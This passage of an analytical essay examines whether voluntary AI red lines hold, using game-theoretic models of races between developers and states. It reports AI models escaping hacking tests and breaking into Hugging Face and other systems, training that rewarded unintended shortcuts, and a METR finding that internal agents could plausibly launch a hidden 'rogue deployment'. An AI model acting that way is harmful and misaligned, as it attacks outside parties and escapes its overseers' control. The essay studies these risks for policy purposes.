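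People who think that red lines merely record a shared interest usually have runaway replication or weapons of mass destruction in mind, which are the easiest cases for their view. No ordinary customer will pay for a system that copies itself across the internet beyond anyone's control. Few people want help with a biological weapon, and a developer that served them would risk ruin for almost no revenue. The developer does not want these lines crossed, but it is still tempted to skimp on safeguards, which cost money and sometimes obstruct legitimate biologists, and doing so may be dangerous.

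A red line on nuclear command is fairly easy for developers to accept too, because they would give up a contract at most. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that the leaders of China and the United States already agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. The campaign's wording is broader and also covers "critical command-and-control decisions". A state that expects only minutes of warning before an attack may want software to make some of those decisions, even if it would never let software launch a missile.

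Impersonation and persuasion are different because the harm may not look like a catastrophe to the company that causes it. A company selling automated sales calls may earn more if listeners take the caller for a human. A political consultant will pay for messages that change more votes, but a manipulated election harms the whole electorate. The line on children's safety raises a similar problem because a chatbot may earn more if it manipulates a lonely teenager into talking for longer. A developer could cross any of these lines for years without a loss that threatened its survival.

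Models that can hack have many lawful buyers, because finding security flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them. The campaign would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents, such as a system that finds and exploits flaws consistently faster than defenders can fix them. A developer has good commercial reasons to build a very similar system and sell it to defenders.

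Hardly anyone wants a system that people cannot shut down, but customers want systems that keep running. Once a hospital or a bank depends on one, switching it off becomes expensive. A developer could gradually lose the practical ability to stop its system by selling reliability, without deciding to give that ability up.

### A customer that wanted the limits removed

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons tested what happens when a powerful customer wants a developer to cross a red line. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models, while Anthropic wanted to keep its exceptions for those two uses. The department had threatened to drop the company,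 to label it a "supply chain risk", and to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry. Amodei observed that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that its model was essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on 4 March it received a letter confirming the label. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only the use of Anthropic's model as a direct part of the department's contracts and would not affect most customers. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company now says it has lost billions of dollars in business, so the refusal cost it many times the value of the $200 million contract.

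Courts have disagreed about whether the government may impose such a loss. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation by two votes to one. Reuters reported that the majority accepted the argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

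In this case a government customer punished Anthropic for restraint, whereas Zuckerberg's argument depends on customers and the law punishing carelessness. Anthropic still held its position, which supports the view that a developer will sometimes do the right thing at great expense. Over a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits, according to *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. But one company's refusal does not enforce a red line if its customer can buy elsewhere, and Amodei offered to help the department move smoothly to another provider.

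Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the campaign's. It objected to domestic mass surveillance but supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current systems are too unreliable and proper oversight doesn't exist yet. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so Anthropic may have less reason to object to them as the technology improves.

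A red line in US law would have changed this dispute. The department demanded any *lawful* use, and Amodei complained that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. If the law had prohibited the two uses, Anthropic could have accepted the department's wording without giving up its limits. When a red line prohibits a use of AI, its main effect may be to restrain the customer.

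### Automated AI research

Developers' profits conflict most clearly with a proposed red line on AI systems that improve AI. A developer whose models can write training code, run experiments and choose the next ones has, in effect, a very large research staff. It can use each improved model to make the next improvements. If two developers start level and one's models improve by 10 percent a month while the other's improve by 15 percent, the second will be about 70 percent ahead after a year.

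Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He said this was beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Some weeks later, Anthropic described its business to investors in its S-1 filing. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the company's plan is to close this loop of self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

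These positions are consistent, because a company can think an activity is dangerous and also think it will go out of business if it alone abstains. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that developers don't want to cross the line. Developers would gain nothing from runaway replication, but automated research may be the most valuable thing their models do.

The campaign's wording avoids some of this conflict. It would prohibit systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", and a developer that tells its models to design their successors has authorised them to do it. Read this way, the red line permits the most profitable form of self-improvement. It is close to redundant, because every developer could accept it and change very little.

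The 2024 Beijing statement opposed systems that improve themselves without human oversight. Oversight is a harder standard to meet than authorisation, because a manager can authorise a six-month research programme in an afternoon, but overseeing it requires people to keep up with what the models are doing. That slows the research, and the faster the models become, the more progress developers lose by waiting for people.

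### A crossing nobody intended

OpenAI had nothing to gain when its models escaped during tests of their hacking ability in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models copied private material from Hugging Face and also got into systems belonging to other outsiders and to OpenAI. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete the tests.

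The closest of the campaign's proposed red lines would ban the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The models were attacking real systems that nobody had asked them to attack, even if a lawyer could object that Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure or that OpenAI had not released anything.

About a month before a security alert on 27 June, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents going online without permission. When the alert came, the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results in unintended ways, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

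The gap between private and social loss is a poor explanation for this incident, because OpenAI may well have lost more from it than everyone else did. Amodei noted that the incident caused no injuries and minimal economic damage, and OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it. But OpenAI had to pause some of its work and delay a major model, and Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation.

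Newport blames negligence. He thinks OpenAI was desperate for a good result on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence, and that wanting to sell shares to the public may have added to the pressure. This would help explain the decision in June, since stopping a test has an immediate drawback and the staff on call may have thought serious harm unlikely. But Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not unique to one company's culture. Newport may therefore be too optimistic in calling such harms "entirely avoidable".

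Accidents still depend partly on incentives, because a developer decides how many people watch its tests, how well it isolates them, and how readily staff may stop them. These are all forms of care in Shavell's model. A developer's own losses may be enough to justify good precautions against an accident as small as this one, but may not be enough for one on the scale that Amodei fears. The same test procedures might have to prevent both.

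### Newcomers and open-weight models

A newcomer worth $10 billion has much less to lose than the large, established developers in the examples so far. At a 5 percent risk of a $50 trillion disaster, its expected loss is at most $500 million, one-hundredth of the larger company's. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save the newcomer only $250 million, so the newcomer would not buy it. Shavell found that under strict liability a company takes less care the fewer assets it has, and that with few enough assets it takes none.

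A newcomer may also gain more by crossing a red line, because it has no business to protect and needs to catch up. It will usually reach a dangerous capability after the leaders do, which gives governments time to learn from them. But a model that can help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a better one already exists. Governments could require every developer to hold substantial assets, though Shavell pointed out that such a rule also shuts out companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. In AI, it would also protect the leaders from competition.

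Publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, can win users quickly and weaken rivals that charge for access. It also lets outside researchers study the model, which benefits the public. But the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies or prevent them from removing the safeguards. If someone uses a copy in an attack, investigators may struggle to trace it, and a court may blame the attacker instead of the developer. The developer itself is therefore likely to lose less from misuse than a company that runs its model on its own computers.

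An open-weight release also changes what a developer must do to respect the red line on shutting systems down. A company that discovers a danger in a model only it runs can switch the model off, but if it has published the weights, it also has to persuade everyone else to delete their copies.

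## Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Two developers who both dread a disaster may keep an unenforced agreement or may both break it, depending on how each of them ranks four outcomes. Game theorists label the outcomes with letters, each standing for one party's payoff:

- R (reward): both hold back.
- T (temptation): this party crosses alone.
- S (sucker's payoff): this party holds back while the other crosses.
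- P (punishment): both cross.

A developer's best reply depends on two comparisons. If T is greater than R, it does better to cross the red line when its rival holds back, and if P is greater than S, it does better to cross when its rival crosses.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Cross | Cross |
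| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Cross | Cross |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Hold back | Cross |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Cross | Hold back |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Hold back | Hold back |

The bakers who could not close on Sundays were in a prisoner's dilemma, which became an assurance game once customers resented a broken truce. In deadlock, each party would rather they both crossed a red line than both held back, so neither wants the line. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each hopes the other will swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In harmony, each party does best by holding back, whatever the other does.

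A verbal description seldom settles which game a danger belongs to. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks. The model classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each of these with an average of three out of six possible games. Its instructions to be inclusive raised the average, but "both sides fear a disaster and both fear falling behind" does fit several rows of the table, and numbers are needed to tell those rows apart.

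### Two developers and one red line

Suppose two equally strong developers each decide whether to cross a red line. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one crosses and there is no disaster, it gets 10 and its rival falls behind and gets 2. If both cross and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 2 and spends 1 on rushing, so its expected payoff is 5. If there is a disaster, each gets −20, whoever causes it.

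If one developer crosses alone, the risk of disaster is p. If both cross, they cut more corners and the risk is 5 percentage points higher. The expected payoffs are:

R = 6

T = 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

S = 2(1 − p) − 20p = 2 − 22p

P = 5 − 25(p + 0.05)

With p at 5 percent, one developer's payoffs are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| This developer holds back | 6 | 0.9 |
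| This developer crosses | 8.5 | 2.5 |

Crossing is the best reply in both columns, so both cross and get 2.5 each, although both would prefer 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With p at 20 percent, the payoffs are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| This developer holds back | 6 | −2.4 |
| This developer crosses | 4 | −1.25 |

Now the best reply is to do whatever the rival does, which makes this an assurance game.

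The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game where T equals R. Setting 10 − 30p equal to 6 gives a risk of about 13 percent. Above that, no developer gains by crossing alone, which is premise 5 of the argument from self-interest. The assurance game lasts until P equals S, at about 58 percent, and above that the game is harmony. This upper boundary is so high because a developer whose rival has already crossed faces most of the danger anyway. Crossing too adds only 5 points to the risk and keeps the developer from falling behind.

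Small changes in the assumptions can produce the other two games, chicken and deadlock. If a race added 15 percentage points to the risk instead of 5, then at p = 5 percent each developer would get 0 if both crossed, less than the 0.9 from holding back alone. The game would then be chicken, and each developer would want to cross first so that the other backs down. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 because it kept a valuable product off the market, the game would be deadlock at any risk below 3 percent.

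The same two developers can also play different games over different red lines. If crossing a line brings no prize, as with runaway self-replication, they are playing a harmony game, however small p is.

### What an unenforced red line would do

In the prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced red line does nothing. At a risk of 5 percent, both developers could sign it in good faith, and each would still gain 2.5 by crossing it if the other kept its word. A penalty above 2.5 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does, but a penalty of 2 would turn the game into chicken, in which one developer crosses and is penalized while the other holds back.

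An unenforced red line may greatly change the outcome of the assurance game. If each developer expects the other to cross, both cross and get −1.25. If a public agreement persuades each that the other will hold back, both hold back and get 6, and the line is self-enforcing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the same conclusion from a similar model and adds that the hard part is assuring each side that the other is complying.

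In a harmony game, the red line is close to redundant, although it could still remind a careless developer of the danger. The critics' claim that red lines are either needless or powerless therefore holds for harmony and the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not cover the range between 13 and 58 percent.

### How much trust restraint requires

Both developers may still cross in an assurance game, because holding back is a gamble on the other's restraint. Let q be the probability that a developer gives to its rival holding back. If the rival does hold back, restraint gains the developer R − T. If the rival crosses, restraint loses it P − S. So it should hold back only if

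q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

At a risk of 20 percent, a developer that shows restraint gains 2 if its rival does the same and loses 1.15 if it doesn't, so the developer needs to be more than 37 percent confident that its rival will show restraint. At a risk of 15 percent, the gain is only 0.5 and the loss is 1.3, so the developer needs to be 72 percent confident.

| Risk p | Each gets if both hold back | Each gets if both cross | Confidence needed to hold back |
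|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 0 | 72% |
| 20% | 6 | −1.25 | 37% |
| 30% | 6 | −3.75 | 15% |

Game theorists call an equilibrium *risk-dominant* if it is the safer choice for a party that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. In this example, crossing is risk-dominant at risks between 13 and about 17 percent, even though both developers would be much better off if both held back. Above that, holding back is risk-dominant. An unenforced red line is therefore least reliable when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

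Trust also has to be mutual. A developer that believes its rival is well-meaning may still cross a red line if it thinks the rival doubts it, since a doubtful rival has reason to cross. The problem gets worse with more developers. If ten developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of holding back, any one of them can be only 63 percent confident that all nine others will, which would be too little if it needed 72 percent confidence to hold back itself.

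### From a race between teams to a trust dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. When each team chooses its equilibrium level of safety, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

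*Racing to the Precipice* also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. A team that can see it is slightly behind may conclude that cutting safety a little would put it in front. This finding is consistent with the case for checking compliance in an assurance game, because the effect of information depends on what each side learns. Restraint is safer for a developer that knows its rival is holding back, but a developer that knows exactly how far ahead its rival is may be more tempted to cross the line. An inspector who reported only whether a developer had kept to the line would avoid some of that problem.

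Much of the later work is about states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that this race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They begin by accepting two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

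They then argue that a race under these assumptions would be extremely dangerous even for the winner:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces is also a mortal threat to the state that built it, if that state loses control. An advantage that arrives suddenly enough to be decisive leaves little time to work out how to keep control.
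- If the system does obey, the few people who command it could overthrow their own government.

A state that weighed all this would prefer to hold back if it believed its rival would too. The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that they are true. If superintelligence brought gradual gains that other states could copy, states would have less reason both to race and to fear a race.

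In their numerical illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0 if read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, and would then describe harmony. With the payoffs given here, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because the confidence a state needs falls as the payoff gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens.

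That conclusion holds for their numbers but not in general. In the worked example at a risk of 15 percent, mutual restraint is worth much more than mutual crossing (6 versus 0), yet each developer still needs to be 72 percent confident that the other will hold back before it does the same. The confidence required depends on how much a developer loses by crossing alone compared with how much it loses by holding back alone.

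In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one.

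They are optimistic about reaching such confidence because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, with the very largest data centres and few ties to the rest of the economy. That expectation is less plausible for developers like Anthropic, whose business plan already includes automating AI research. An inspector might find that the dangerous project and the ordinary product are the same.

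Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one set of payoffs can produce either game. Their report for the research organisation RAND is more neutral than its title. Two states each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A state that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

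(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a state gains from a better chance of coming first. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent, that gain is 2. With a shared loss of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and with a shared loss of 3, it is an assurance game.

Harmony cannot occur in this model, because the first state to accelerate causes all the harm and a second adds nothing to it. A state that holds back after its rival has accelerated therefore loses by doing so and prevents no harm. The worked example is slightly more hopeful, because a second crossing adds 5 points of risk, which a developer can avoid by holding back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding cumulative existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

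### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

Real rivals are seldom equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of different strength that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing is faster but carries a 15 percent risk that the winner loses control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing is slower but completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, so a pause in this model is closer to a slow, careful project than to a permanent ban.

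The outcome depends on four variables:

- the *capability gap*, which is how far the leader is ahead;
- the *winner's advantage*, from 0 if the loser of a safe race does just as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1;
- *technological uncertainty*, which they describe as uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build it.

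Roussel and colleagues differ most from Armstrong and colleagues in the third variable. Armstrong and colleagues did not let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning. Allowing this adds two new situations, for a total of four, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds".

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
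| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Their formulas show how bad a disaster has to be. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale) and the two states are level. Both race unless losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in the Trust world, and beyond that both pause. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold drops to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect.

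The uncertainty variable measures how far luck, as opposed to strength and speed, decides who wins. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners. The variable's name is slightly misleading, because in the formulas one state always builds superintelligence.

Subversion is the most troubling of the four for supporters of unenforced red lines. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. When a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. The leader already expects to win and does not want a disaster to spoil its victory, while the laggard has less to protect because it expects to lose.

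A small AI company chasing a large one may be in the same position. In Subversion, an unenforced red line changes nothing, because the leader would hold back without it and the laggard ignores it. Better communication would not help, because the laggard already knows that the leader is holding back. Only a penalty on the laggard, or a smaller prize for winning, would stop the laggard from crossing the line.

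Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. The race ends when the first superintelligence appears, and each state chooses only once, although real rivals can watch each other and reconsider. They expect that a pause would be rational in fewer cases if there were more than two states.

They also argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, public statements by researchers, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is fair evidence of what researchers and the public think, but the model depends on the payoffs of the people who decide. In September 2026 President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

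### When relative power counts for more than shared danger

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, take the opposite view and model the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate threat, whereas the harm from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, lies in the future. Each side therefore cares about its capability relative to its rival's. Its payoff is

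own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how strongly it minds the rival's strength. If safety work slows the growth of capability, each side does best by cutting that work to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to competing AI companies.

Their conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster. A side gains by racing however dangerous the race is, even if ψ is zero. The value of ψ determines whether both sides end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose capability is 1 for a side that holds back and 2 for a side that races. If ψ is 2, each gets −1 when both hold back and −2 when both race, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 0.5 when both hold back and 1 when both race, which is deadlock. Catalini and colleagues do include the harm that misalignment does to society, but they assume that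 the rivals ignore it.

Rivalry still matters when the payoffs again include the possible disaster. In the worked example, suppose each developer subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own whenever no disaster happens. Mutual restraint is then worth only 3 to each, while a successful lone crossing is worth 9. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma up to a disaster risk of about 21 percent, instead of 13 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, an unenforced line could have worked between developers who cared only about their own results, but it would not work between these rivals.

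Another objection is that the side that keeps its word would have no deterrent. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, points out that a country can deter an attack by owning nuclear weapons without firing them. He argues that people who fear superintelligence see building it and using it as the same act. A side that held back from building it would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

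The post replies that Ash's figure is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. In its model, where neither side gains or loses anything if nobody builds, the prisoner's dilemma ends when the probability of doom reaches

W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. How bad it would be to *lose* the race does not appear in the formula at all. A developer deciding whether to cross while its rival holds back is not worried about losing.

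This is correct, but the fear of losing still raises the amount of trust that each side needs. In the worked example at a risk of 20 percent, suppose that falling behind were as bad as a disaster, worth −20 instead of 2. If both developers crossed, each would get −9.5, and a developer that held back alone would get −20. The game would still be an assurance game, but a developer would need to be 84 percent confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 37 percent. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed this attitude. People who hold it would not necessarily cross, but they need much stronger proof that the other side is holding back.

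In an assurance game, a country may start racing because it wrongly believes its rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The evidence is mixed, since the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China might start racing because Americans say it already is, the two countries are in an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma China would race regardless of what Americans said.

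Most of these models concern states, and a company may value a disaster differently. The worked example values a disaster at −20, far below the 2 a developer gets for falling behind. This is reasonable for an executive who expects to die in it, but shareholders who care only about their investment may see little difference between a global disaster and an ordinary bankruptcy. If a disaster counts as 0 instead of −20, crossing alone is worth 10(1 − p), which is more than 6 at any risk below 40 percent. At risks of 20 or 30 percent, a developer that decides as its shareholders would is then in a prisoner's dilemma, while one whose leaders feared for their own lives could rely on an unenforced red line.

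## Whether rivals can hold back without an enforcer

The games so far gave each developer a single choice, but real developers can watch their rivals and respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard when both sides want it.

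Rivals who meet repeatedly can do some of the enforcing themselves. Suppose the two bakers in the original Sunday game, a prisoner's dilemma, agree to close, and each threatens to open every Sunday from then on if the other breaks the truce. A baker who opens alone gets 4 a week instead of 3 until the other notices, and 2 a week instead of 3 afterwards. If both bakers value each week's payoff at 95 percent of the previous week's, breaking the truce leaves a baker worse off as long as the other would notice within 13 weeks. The truce is then self-enforcing, though it would fail if the bakers played only once.

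Retaliation works less well between AI developers. A disaster may end the rivalry before anyone can retaliate, and a developer that races in secret may gain a lead that its rival never closes.

### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. Their model, which they published in September, works as follows:

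1. Each developer chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can currently handle. It advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a race.
3. There is no risk while both developers are at or below the threshold. Once either passes it, both face a risk of disaster, which rises (or at least never falls) as the more advanced developer gets further beyond the threshold.
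4. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.

A red line in this setting would forbid developers to pass the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a developer with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much a developer's own progress raises its profit and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if both advance equally. The value of a developer's whole future is

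V = ∫ e^(−rt) × e^(−Λ(t)) × e^(αA(t) − βB(t)) dt

Here r is the discount rate and Λ(t) is the risk accumulated by time t, so e^(−Λ(t)) is the chance that no disaster has happened yet. A developer that races past the threshold earns more while it survives but is less likely to survive.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A developer that follows the *racing* strategy always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, two developers that are level race until they reach the threshold, then both advance at speed g, the same speed as safety. If they are above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be too long. If one developer is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait.

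### Three levels of risk

Suppose that safety advances half as fast as developers do when they race. If only one developer races, its profit grows 40 percent a year and its rival's shrinks 30 percent. If both race, each one's profit grows 10 percent a year. If both pace, each one's profit grows 5 percent a year, without risk. Owners discount the future at 15 percent a year, and the yearly risk is the same at any distance beyond the threshold. The table shows what each developer's future is worth, in multiples of its present annual profit, if both start at the threshold.

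| Yearly risk beyond the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

At a risk of 3 percent, a promise to pace forever would not hold. Racing adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth, which more than makes up for the risk, and a developer can secure at least the 12.5 by racing, whatever its rival does. In general, developers can only race when the yearly risk is below

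(1 − g)(α − β)

which is 5 percent in the example. If the risk varies during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant risk that would make the race worth the same.

At 10 percent, both developers prefer pacing, and they can sustain it with the same threat the bakers use. Each paces for as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. A developer that started racing would get 6.7 instead of 10 if its rival responded at once. But racing is also stable, because neither developer can remove the danger by slowing down alone. As in an assurance game, an unenforced red line could lead both to pace instead.

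A developer may also lose little by trying to start pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival draws level, discovers that the rival will not slow down too, and resumes racing. It ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Racing whatever happens stops being stable when the risk exceeds

(1 − g)α

or 20 percent in the example. Suppose a developer at the threshold is ahead of a rival that never slows down. By pacing until the rival catches up, the leader gives up 20 percentage points of profit growth but removes all risk for a while. If the risk is 25 percent a year, even this temporary safety is worth the cost.

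"Low" risk in this model can still be very dangerous. At 3 percent a year, a race has a 45 percent chance of ending in disaster within 20 years. The developers run that risk because they stand to lose only profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted some of the harm to society.

### What makes pacing easier

Higher risk favours pacing because it makes racers more likely to lose their future profits. Faster safety progress helps mainly because it lets developers that keep pace with safety grow faster. If safety advanced at 80 percent of racing speed instead of 50, the two cutoffs in the example would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2 and 8 percent. Pacing would then be possible at a risk of 3 percent, and racing would no longer be stable at 10 percent.

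Funding safety research may not be enough, though. If the risk starts at zero at the threshold and rises steadily as developers move past it, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the racing developers do.

Patience matters when the risk grows during a race, because the worst years come later and owners who discount the future heavily give them little weight. If the risk is the same at any distance beyond the threshold, as in the example, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

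Pacing also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so pausing sacrifices growth without immediately removing the risk. In the example with a 10 percent risk, two evenly matched developers would wait for safety to catch up if that took less than about 3.2 years, and would race if it took longer. An agreement that would hold today may therefore fail if governments reach it a few years later.

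A leader that is not too far past what is safe may pause while its follower races. Roussel and colleagues found the same pattern in their Subversion world, where the pause did not remove the danger. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower stops racing once it catches up, so pausing can lead both to hold back, although the leader has to give up its lead.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

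The threat to race after a breach works only if the other developer notices it. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn for months how capable they are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A developer that secretly races during this lag builds up a lead, and its rival can never close the gap because both have the same top speed. In the example, a year of secrecy gives the cheating developer a lead equal to six months of racing.

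The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the risk. Their formula gives these limits for the example:

| Yearly risk beyond the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2 years |
| 10% | 3 years and 4 months |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm just above the lower cutoff of 5 percent. Below that, developers can't sustain pacing even with a very short lag, and above 20 percent they can sustain it however long the lag is.

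The model assumes that a hidden system causes no risk until its developer deploys it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during internal tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. If hidden systems are dangerous, cheating is less attractive than the model implies, because the developer that cheats endangers itself sooner. But it also endangers its rivals before they know there is anything to respond to.

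Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study developers that can stop only once and for good. Each learns that the other has stopped after a random delay, and suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how much they trust each other:

- With low trust, both race until disaster.
- With intermediate trust, they may both stop at once or both race until disaster.
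- With high trust, two developers that are both willing to stop will almost certainly do so.

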